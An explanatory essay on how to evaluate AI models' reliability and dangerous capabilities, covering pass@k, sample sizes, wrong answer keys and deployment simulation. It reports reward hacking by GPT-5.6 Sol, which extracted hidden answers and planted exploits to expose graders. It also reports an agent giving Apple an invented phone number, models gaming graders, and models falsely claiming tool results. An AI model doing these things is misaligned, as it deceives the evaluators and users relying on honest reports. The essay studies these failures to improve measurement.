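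The weakest premise is that the determined person can do all this. The AI Security Institute points out that malicious users differ in their skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the subject, and the computing power they can afford. An amateur who can't tell working malware from broken malware can't pick out the successful attempts. So "best case" has to mean the best result a particular kind of attacker could get. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* similarly recommends allowing many attempts when the threat under study allows them.

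Best-case tests can also give early warning, since something that is expensive and awkward today may soon be cheap. In *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues asked an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They were willing to solve CAPTCHAs for it, because a CAPTCHA would block the agent without showing whether it could publish an app. The agent needed avoidable help once, when it couldn't find login details they had already given it. It also gave Apple's reviewers an invented phone number, and they approved the app.

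The run cost about $1,000, but only $25 of that went on building and submitting the app. Most of the rest went on checking whether Apple had approved it. The researchers warned Apple because a spammer could repeat the process thousands of times. The phone number wouldn't matter to a spammer, but it would to a business that wanted Apple to be able to reach it. One run is enough to show that the agent can succeed, but not how often it would.

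### The case for testing ordinary use

Most people who use a model are in a different position:

1. The user makes one attempt and acts on the result.
2. Often the user can't check the result, or could check it only by doing the work again.
3. If the result is wrong, the user or someone the user serves bears the cost.
4. So the user needs to know how often a single attempt succeeds under normal conditions.

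Princeton's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an airline's agent that approves a refund on three of five identical attempts. If the customers are entitled to the refund, the agent scores 100% on pass@5 and wrongly turns away two customers in five. The airline may also have to pay for these errors. Princeton cites *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian case, as establishing that organisations are legally responsible for what their agents tell people.

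The argument is much weaker when somebody checks the work. In *New Paper*, a summary of the Princeton reliability study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish augmentation, where a person reviews the output, from automation, where nobody does. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be a useful assistant but too unreliable to work unsupervised.

Rabanser and colleagues also consider whether reliability would stop mattering if accuracy became high enough. For unsupervised work with high stakes, they think this would take an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999%. The hypothetical model that multiplies correctly 98.8% of the time would reach only about 99.8% even if it used its calculator in every run where it now answers directly. They doubt that agents built on language models are on track for such figures, and expect each tenfold cut in failures to be as hard as the one before, though they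 say this forecast could be wrong.

Kapoor, Rabanser and Narayanan also co-wrote the App Store study, so they have argued for both kinds of testing. The two positions are consistent because a spammer and an airline passenger need to know different things. Which figure matters depends on the consequences of a failed attempt and whether anyone can recognise a good one.

### When a user can retry

Best-case figures make most sense when a success is easy to check. In AISI's hacking exercises, an agent has to find a hidden piece of text called a flag. It can submit any number of answers, and software checks each one immediately. AISI gave nine models ten attempts at each of 71 such tasks, and the newest model from each of two developers solved 55% of them at least once. A model that finds a flag in 10% of attempts has a 65% chance of finding it at least once in ten attempts, and the failed attempts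 use up only computing time.

Here it helps to report pass@k together with the average cost per success, which is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. AISI found that this cost falls at first as the agent's budget grows, because very short runs rarely succeed. It later rises, because the extra budget only prolongs runs in which the agent has already made a fatal error or hit a problem it can't solve.

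A real attacker might not get ten attempts, because a failed break-in can alert the defenders. In that case pass@10 would overstate the danger.

When one error ruins a long task, the same model can be far more useful to someone who can check its work than to someone who can't. Suppose a task has 100 steps, and the model gets each one right 99% of the time. A single run succeeds only 37% of the time, and a user who can't check the result won't know whether it did. A user who can check the finished result, and rerun the task if it failed, will need 2.7 runs on average, or about 273 steps. A user who can check after every ten steps, and repeat only the ten that failed, will need about 111 steps on average.

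Evaluators also have to state the computing budget they gave the model. METR (2026) notes that most evaluations report a score at a fixed budget. AISI found that testing this way can systematically underestimate what agents can do, especially newer ones. With more computing, success rates rose by up to 25%, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*. A low budget is therefore a flaw in a test of the best a model can do, but a reliability test should use the budget that the product gives its users, however small.

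### When one failure is enough

Retrying doesn't help after an irreversible action. Suppose an agent that tidies a company's files has a 1 in 1,000 chance of deleting the main database in each session. Its success rate could be as high as 99.9%, but the chance of at least one deletion over 1,000 sessions is 63%. In an average accuracy score, that deletion counts as one failure, the same as a report in the wrong format.

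An evaluator should report the rate of irreversible errors alongside the success rate. Princeton researchers stress the value of rollback where no human can catch a mistake before it takes effect. With a working backup, a deletion can be undone and counts as an ordinary failure, so the rate of irreversible errors can fall even though the model hasn't changed.

When an evaluator uses pass@k to measure a rare harmful act, the harm counts as a success, so a higher score is worse. The score is the chance of at least one harmful act in k attempts. It equals 1 minus pass^k with harmless behaviour counted as a success, so someone testing for danger and someone testing for reliability would calculate the same number if they agreed on k. For a malicious user, k is the number of attempts that person can make. If the model might cause the harm without anyone asking, k is the total number of times people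 use it.

If each attempt has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a harmful result, the model is harmless 99.99% of the time, which is within the range that Rabanser and colleagues ask for. But an attacker who makes 10,000 attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful result, and a million ordinary uses would produce about 100. A test of 100 runs would show none 99% of the time.

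### Is the setup to blame?

A developer might object that skipped reasoning and missed tool calls are faults of the setup and are weak evidence about the model. This objection is often right when the claim is about the model's ability. If a simple change makes the model reason or call the tool, and the people the claim concerns would make that change, the failure doesn't show that the model lacks the ability.

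In AISI's hacking tests, one model refused to engage in at least 30% of its attempts, so AISI could not say whether it could solve those tasks. AISI also set reasoning to high for every reasoning model, but two models from one developer scarcely used reasoning tokens. One of those two was among the models that solved 55% of the tasks, and it might have solved more if it had reasoned more. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* also reports that two agents called a tool in fewer than half their turns, despite instructions to call one in every turn.

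The same tests also show that the harness alone doesn't explain the missed tool calls. All nine models ran in the same kind of harness, so they should have missed calls at similar rates if it were the only cause, but some called a tool on nearly every turn. AISI thinks better prompts might raise the low rates of tool use. Even so, a company choosing between models would want to know which ones need special prompting to use their tools.

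A reliability claim has to be about the deployed system and name its version and settings, because failures affect users whether the model or the harness causes them. When Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort, for example, users got worse results even though the model's underlying ability was unchanged.

Not every failure in a reliability test should count. The International Network says elicitation still matters in such tests, because the results must reflect how the model would perform in practice. For example, if the calculator connection drops in the test but not in the product, the tester should fix it and repeat the run. If it also drops in the product, the failed runs should count.

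### What counts as a success

An evaluator also has to decide which attempts count as successes. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests used to grade it.

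METR calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a task, with four honest successes, three honest failures and three cheats. Its success rate is 40% if the evaluator counts the cheats as failures, 70% if they count as successes, and 57% if they are dropped. Counting them as failures assumes that the model would have failed all three attempts without cheating, and counting them as successes assumes that it would have succeeded at all three. Dropping them assumes that it would have done as well as it did on the honest attempts. That assumption is doubtful too, because a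 model may well cheat most on the tasks it finds hardest. In Sol's case, dropping the cheats also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

For a user who wants working software, a model that cheats to pass the tests has failed. METR's standard method therefore comes closest of the three to measuring reliability, though METR notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

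Which measure to report is less clear for a danger threshold. An answer key left in a test environment won't be there in a real project, so succeeding by finding it is weak evidence that the model can do the project. But finding and exploiting a hidden flaw is itself a hacking skill, and a tester who marks it as a failure discards evidence of that skill. It would be better to report such successes separately.

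Another approach, recommended in METR's 2024 guidelines, is to alter the task and run it again when a success is "spurious", for example when a bug gives a wrong solution a high score. The guidelines allow this only if there is a clear bug, or if a new test with people shows that the task has become easier, because a developer could otherwise make a model look safer by explaining its successes away. Where Sol exploited a bug, a repaired task would show what it could do without the shortcut.

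The choice of scoring also changes Sol's rank. At 11.3 hours, it is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead of both. METR regards none of the three figures as a robust measurement. Its judgment that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied.

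More than one tester has found this problem, and in more than one model. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, searched the logs of its own agent tests and found models that had come across solutions or gamed the grader.

### Figures for each decision

A single figure is seldom enough for a decision. The table pairs each success rate with the other number that a decision-maker would need.

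| Decision | Main figure | Second figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Has the model crossed a danger threshold? | pass@k, with the elicitation and number of attempts that a plausible attacker could manage | Cost per success |
| Can an agent work unsupervised? | Success rate of the deployed system on one attempt, or pass^k if it must succeed every time | Rate of irreversible errors |
| Is the model useful to someone who checks its work? | Success rate of the deployed system on one attempt | Cost of checking an answer |
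| Is a rare harmful act likely to happen? | Chance of the act per attempt | Number of attempts expected |
| Should the developer improve the setup or the model? | Best-case success rate | Success rate of the deployed system |

A shop that uses the hypothetical multiplication model to calculate 1,000 invoices and sends them out unchecked needs the deployed figure of 98.8%, which means about 12 invoices will be wrong. The model's developer also needs the best-case figure of 99.9%, because the gap between the two shows that calculator use should be improved before arithmetic.

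## How to test reliability

A test of the deployed system measures the success rate that users get. Repeating it with the calculator or the reasoning forced shows how many of the failures come from skipping them. An evaluator can get both figures in six steps:

1. Fix the system as users have it. Write down the model version, instructions, tools, effort setting, output limit and dates, and change nothing during the test.
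2. Draw tasks at random from real requests and check the answer key.
3. Run every task several times, starting each run from the same point, which may be a new conversation or the middle of a long one.
4. For every run, save the answer, the number of reasoning tokens and the harness's log of tool calls.
5. Report the overall accuracy, the share of runs on each route and the accuracy on each route.
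6. Repeat the tasks with the reasoning or the tool forced. The rise in accuracy is what the gap costs.

Recording whether the model reasoned or used tools for each answer takes little work, because Anthropic's API counts the reasoning tokens in each reply and the harness already handles the tool calls. Claude tends to think less as a conversation grows, so a test that uses only opening messages would overstate how often it reasons.

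### Forcing the route

Accuracy by route shows where errors occur, but not what caused them. A model with adaptive thinking mostly skips reasoning on tasks that look easy, so the tasks it answers directly tend to be easier than the ones it reasons about. These hypothetical figures describe 1,000 runs of easy multiplications and 1,000 runs of hard ones.

| Tasks | Direct runs | Correct | Runs with reasoning | Correct |
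| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 900 | 882 (98%) | 100 | 100 (100%) |
| Hard | 50 | 15 (30%) | 950 | 855 (90%) |
| All | 950 | 897 (94%) | 1,050 | 955 (91%) |

Reasoning improves accuracy on both kinds of task, but the bottom row makes it look harmful because the runs with reasoning include nearly all the hard tasks. If the evaluator forces reasoning on every run, and reasoning works as well on each kind of task as it did before, the model gets 95% right. As deployed, it gets 92.6%, so skipping reasoning lowers accuracy by 2.4 percentage points.

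Comparing the routes within a single task avoids this mistake, but it only works on tasks where the model sometimes takes each route. Even then, something else may affect both the route and the answer. For example, a busy server might drop calculator calls and also cut replies short, which would make the direct runs look worse than skipping the calculator alone would make them look. It is safer to assign runs at random to the deployed version or the forced one, and to mix the two throughout the day.

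To force a tool call, the harness can write the opening of the call itself, or reject any reply that doesn't contain one. Forcing reasoning is harder on recent Claude models, because developers can only encourage it. Anthropic advises them to run a representative sample of requests with and without the extra wording, and to compare how often the model thinks as well as how good its answers are. From that comparison, an evaluator can estimate

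effect of reasoning = (change in accuracy) / (change in the share of runs with reasoning)

Suppose an added phrase raises the share of runs with reasoning from 80% to 95%, and accuracy from 90% to 93%. Accuracy in the runs that switched to reasoning then rose by an average of 20 percentage points (3/15). This calculation requires measuring accuracy across every run that received the phrase, whether or not the model reasoned. It also assumes the phrase helps only by making the model reason when it otherwise wouldn't. If the phrase also improves the reasoning in other runs, the estimate is too high.

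### How many runs a rare failure needs

If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failure in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a test with no failures:

95% upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 100 runs without a failure, the true rate could still be about 3%. After 1,000, it could be about 0.3%.

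The same equation gives the number of runs needed to see a failure at least once. If a failure happens 1% of the time, 299 runs give a 95% chance of seeing it, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%. GPT-5.4's false reports about tools occur in about one reply in 480, so the same chance of seeing one takes roughly 1,440 runs.

Detecting a change in the rate takes far more runs. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the size of test needed to compare two models. For repeated runs of one task it reduces to

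n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power). Telling a 1% failure rate from a 2% one takes about 2,300 runs of each version. With only 300 runs of each, a team would detect the difference about one time in six.

The usual 95% confidence interval, which Miller recommends for large tests, is unsuitable when failures are rare. It is the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For three failures in 300 runs, this gives a failure rate between −0.1% and 2.1%, but a rate can't be negative. For no failures, the interval's width is zero. An exact binomial interval, which statistical software can calculate, gives 0.2% to 2.9% for the three failures.

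### Repeated runs and different tasks

These calculations assume that the runs are independent. Repeated runs of one task are independent evidence about that task, but not about others. A model could get 4,738 × 6,291 right 1,000 times in a row and still fail on 7,396 × 8,254.

Miller therefore treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. With n questions and K runs of each, the variance of the average score is

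[Var(x) + E(σ²)/K] / n

Here x is the model's true success rate on a question, Var(x) is how much that rate varies between questions, and E(σ²) is the average variance between runs of the same question. Extra runs reduce only the run-to-run part. In Miller's example, where success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, going from one run per question to two cuts the total variance by a third, and going from one to six cuts it by five-ninths. More runs can never cut it by more than two-thirds.

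For a fixed total number of runs, testing more questions with fewer runs each gives a more precise average. Repeated runs are still needed to find tasks that fail only sometimes and to calculate pass^k.

Pooling repeated answers as if each came from a different question makes the margin of error too small. Suppose a model always solves 18 of 20 tasks and always fails the other two, and a tester runs each task 50 times. Pooling the 1,000 answers gives an accuracy of 90%, plus or minus 1.9 percentage points. Calculating from the 20 task averages gives plus or minus 13.5 points, which is the correct margin because the test included only 20 tasks.

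Closely related tasks cause the same problem. The benchmark MGSM has 250 maths questions, each in ten languages. When Miller grouped the translations of each question, the standard error for an Anthropic model rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, grouping the questions by passage roughly tripled the standard error. In a calculator test, five rewordings of the same multiplication should count as one group.

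Running two versions on the same questions makes the comparison more precise, because both versions tend to do worse on the same questions. The evaluator calculates the difference in score on each question, then averages the differences. In one of Miller's examples, this reduces the variance by a third. Even with pairing, he calculates that a test needs about 969 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference. Anthropic's first tests of Claude Code missed a drop of about that size.

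### Wrong answer keys

If 1% of the answers in a benchmark's answer key are wrong, a model that fails 1% of the time appears to fail about twice as often. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) looked for such errors in 15 popular benchmarks. They gave the questions to several leading models and read every question on which at least one model disagreed with the key. They corrected wrong answers and removed ambiguous or contradictory questions. They call the revised versions "platinum" benchmarks, on which a perfect score should be possible.

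Researchers removed 26 faulty questions from a sample of 300 school maths problems in the benchmark GSM8K. Faulty questions had caused 48% of the models' apparent errors on GSM8K and 77% on SVAMP, a similar benchmark. They had caused none on two sets of logic puzzles generated by a program. Generating the questions with a program can also protect a calculator test, because the program can work out the exact products.

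Many of the remaining failures were on simple problems. In one, the task was to work out how many six-seat buses a school needed for 4,422 students. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly divided to get 737, then rounded up to 738 even though 737 was already a whole number. It made this mistake on 20% of attempts at similar problems whose answer was a prime number. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may not make it. But people had been blaming the last few per cent of errors on bad questions, which would have hidden this mistake.

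The method misses a wrong answer if every model agrees with it, so Vendrow and colleagues treat their counts as minimums.

Wrong answer keys can also make a model look overconfident. Rabanser and colleagues compared results on τ-bench's full set of airline tasks with results on the 26 tasks with no known errors. On the smaller set, accuracy rose and the models' stated confidence matched their results better, because agents that were confident and right were no longer marked wrong. Consistency did not reliably improve, probably because an agent wrongly failed on every run already counts as consistent.

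### Temperature zero

Repeated runs are still needed at temperature 0 because outputs can vary with the load on the server. This happens on ordinary processors as well as on graphics chips. An older explanation was that processor cores finish their work in an unpredictable order, but Willison (2025) quotes Thinking Machines Lab's reply that a typical pass through a model usually contains no addition that depends on this order.

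An evaluator who does all the runs when server traffic is low may see less variation than users do. Thinking Machines Lab has published code that addresses this problem, but only the server's operator can use it.

Testing at temperature 0 can also change the result. Suppose a model answers a true-or-false question correctly 60% of the time at its normal temperature. At temperature 0 it always picks the likelier answer, so it would get that question right every time, but its score on a question it normally gets right 40% of the time would fall to 0%. In one of Miller's examples, lowering the temperature triples the variance between questions, and in another it raises the expected score from 67% to 75%. He advises against lowering it unless the evaluator wants to study the model at that temperature. Rabanser and colleagues used temperature 0 because they wanted to measure the variation that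 remains without sampling. A test of a product should use the product's temperature.

### Tool faults and false claims

An evaluator can also break the tools on purpose, as Rabanser and colleagues did with connection, login and tool-calling errors, and calculate

fault robustness = (accuracy with faults) / (accuracy without faults), capped at 1

Most models in the study scored close to 1, but random faults are easy to overcome by trying again. If each attempt fails independently 20% of the time, the rate used in the study, all three of three attempts fail only 0.8% of the time. Real outages often last longer, so the evaluator should also switch the tool off for whole runs. The best reply may then be to admit that the tool is unavailable, and the results should count these admissions separately from wrong answers.

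To find false claims about tools, the evaluator compares each reply with the harness's log.

| Claim in the reply | Harness log | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The calculator gave 29,806,758 | A call that returned 29,806,758 | True claim |
| The calculator gave 29,814,758 | A call that returned 29,806,758 | Misreported result |
| The calculator gave 29,814,758 | No call | Invented result |
| The calculator was unavailable | A call that returned 29,806,758 | False denial |

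A program can compare the numbers, but finding the claims in ordinary prose usually takes a language model. People should check that model's labels on a sample of replies, including some it didn't flag. The model's accuracy may depend heavily on how clear the cases are. In OpenAI's tests, its monitor for GPT-5.5's coding work caught 97.6% of clearly serious misbehaviour but only 69% of borderline cases.

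### Replaying real conversations

A developer whose product is already in use can test a new model on what users actually ask. OpenAI does this with deployment simulation, the method it used to forecast GPT-5.4's false reports. Williams and colleagues take a random sample of recent conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. A grader then labels these replies, and the share it flags is the forecast. After release, the same grader labels the new model's replies to real users, so OpenAI can check the forecast's accuracy.

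According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 per 100,000 replies, that would mean a forecast of 15 or 6.7. Simulating deployment also avoids a common weakness of artificial tests, which models can often recognise. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones. For some traditional tests, the figure was almost 100%.

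The simulation is better at forecasting large changes than small ones, but a developer doesn't know in advance which rates will change a lot. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues found no evidence that the simulation was more accurate overall than assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would continue. It did better on 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but on only 3 of the other 9.

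To find the source of the errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own real conversations. Since the model and the requests were the same, any difference from the real rates had to come from the replay. Without that error, the largest miss would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold.

Tools cause much of the difficulty, because a web page or file may have changed since the original conversation. For coding agents, OpenAI uses another language model to simulate the tools. At first, a judge comparing real and simulated runs mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. That rose to 49.5%, close to chance, after OpenAI gave the simulating model more information, such as the code as it was at the time and records of past tool calls.

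OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reports a smaller median error of 1.2-fold, from a test that replayed GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5 itself. The test measures how faithful the replay is, and leaves out any error from users asking a new model for different things. It covers disallowed content, such as harassment, rather than false claims about tools. The errors above the median were mostly in rare categories of content, where chance could explain them.

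Outsiders can run a rougher version of this test on public chat logs. OpenAI's estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44 when it used one such collection, WildChat, and 1.75 when it used its own recent data. Even OpenAI does not expect to measure behaviour rarer than about one message in 200,000.

### Failures too rare to sample

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, describe a way to forecast failures that a test has not yet produced. An ordinary test records whether each prompt caused a failure, so a prompt that causes one 1 time in 1,000 would probably pass. The researchers instead estimate the probability that each prompt causes a failure, either by sampling many replies or from the probabilities the model assigns to tokens.

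The highest of these probabilities rises in a regular way as the number of prompts grows. The researchers convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, and extend the line to larger numbers of prompts. On this line, each tenfold increase in prompts multiplies −ln p by the same factor.

In an invented example, the riskiest of 100 prompts has a failure probability p of 0.01%, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a p of 0.1%. The value of −ln p therefore falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If it falls by another quarter each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, the riskiest of 10,000 prompts should fail about 0.56% of the time, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 2.1%.

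Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, and their forecasts were within a factor of ten in 86% of their misuse tests. That margin is wide, but a developer can still use such a forecast to anticipate a problem that a small test would miss. In the misuse tests, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

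The forecasts depend on only ten prompts, so a different sample can change them considerably. They also assume that future prompts will resemble the test prompts, which may not be true if attackers adapt. The researchers tested forecasts only up to about 1,000 times the number of prompts they started with, far fewer than the billions a popular model receives.

### A worked test of a calculator assistant

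Every number in this example is invented. A shop uses an AI assistant with a calculator to work out customers' invoice totals, and sends the invoices without checking them. The shop wants fewer than 1% of them to be wrong.

The evaluator draws 612 of last month's orders at random, taking no more than one from any customer. A program calculates the correct totals from the price list. Two other models also calculate the totals, and a person reads every order on which either model disagrees with the program. The person removes 12 orders whose wording allows two totals. The evaluator will have to report the removal, because customers will keep sending such orders.

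For each of the remaining 600 orders, the evaluator runs the deployed assistant five times. The evaluator also runs a second version five times, with a harness that rejects any reply without a calculator call. The two versions alternate over a week, with all other settings as in the product. The deployed assistant gives these results:

| Route | Runs | Correct | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calculator | 2,910 | 2,901 (99.7%) | 9 |
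| Reasoning without the calculator | 60 | 54 (90%) | 6 |
| Direct | 30 | 12 (40%) | 18 |
| All | 3,000 | 2,967 (98.9%) | 33 |

The 33 errors come from just 15 orders, and the assistant got three of those wrong all five times. The evaluator calculates an error rate of 1.1% from the averages for each of the 600 orders, with a 95% interval of 0.4% to 1.8%. The assistant may or may not meet the shop's target.

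With the calculator forced, there are 12 errors in 3,000 runs, or 0.4%. Comparing the two versions order by order, the evaluator finds that forcing the calculator lowers the error rate by 0.7 percentage points, with an interval of 0.1 to 1.3. If the evaluator had ignored that both versions received the same orders, the interval would have been −0.1 to 1.5, and the test would have been inconclusive. The narrower interval is still rough, because two orders that the assistant always answered directly account for 10 of the 21 errors avoided.

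The evaluator then switches the calculator off and runs each order once more. In 510 replies, the assistant says it can't calculate the total. It gives the right total in 54 and a wrong one in 36. In 9 of those 36, it claims that the total came from the calculator, although the log contains no result.

The evaluator also checks whether the assistant ever charged a customer without approval, and finds no cases in the 3,000 deployed runs. Those runs cover only 600 orders, so the cautious upper bound on the rate of such charges is 3/600, or 0.5%, rather than 3/3,000.

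The reported result might read:

> We tested the assistant on 600 of last month's orders, five times each, with the product's settings. We left out 12 ambiguous orders. The assistant gave the right total 98.9% of the time (95% interval 98.2% to 99.6%) and used the calculator in 97% of runs. Requiring the calculator raised accuracy to 99.6%, a gain of 0.7 points (0.1 to 1.3). With the calculator off, 6% of replies gave a wrong total, and a quarter of those falsely credited the calculator. We recommend requiring the calculator, then testing that version on new orders before relying on it to meet the 1% target.
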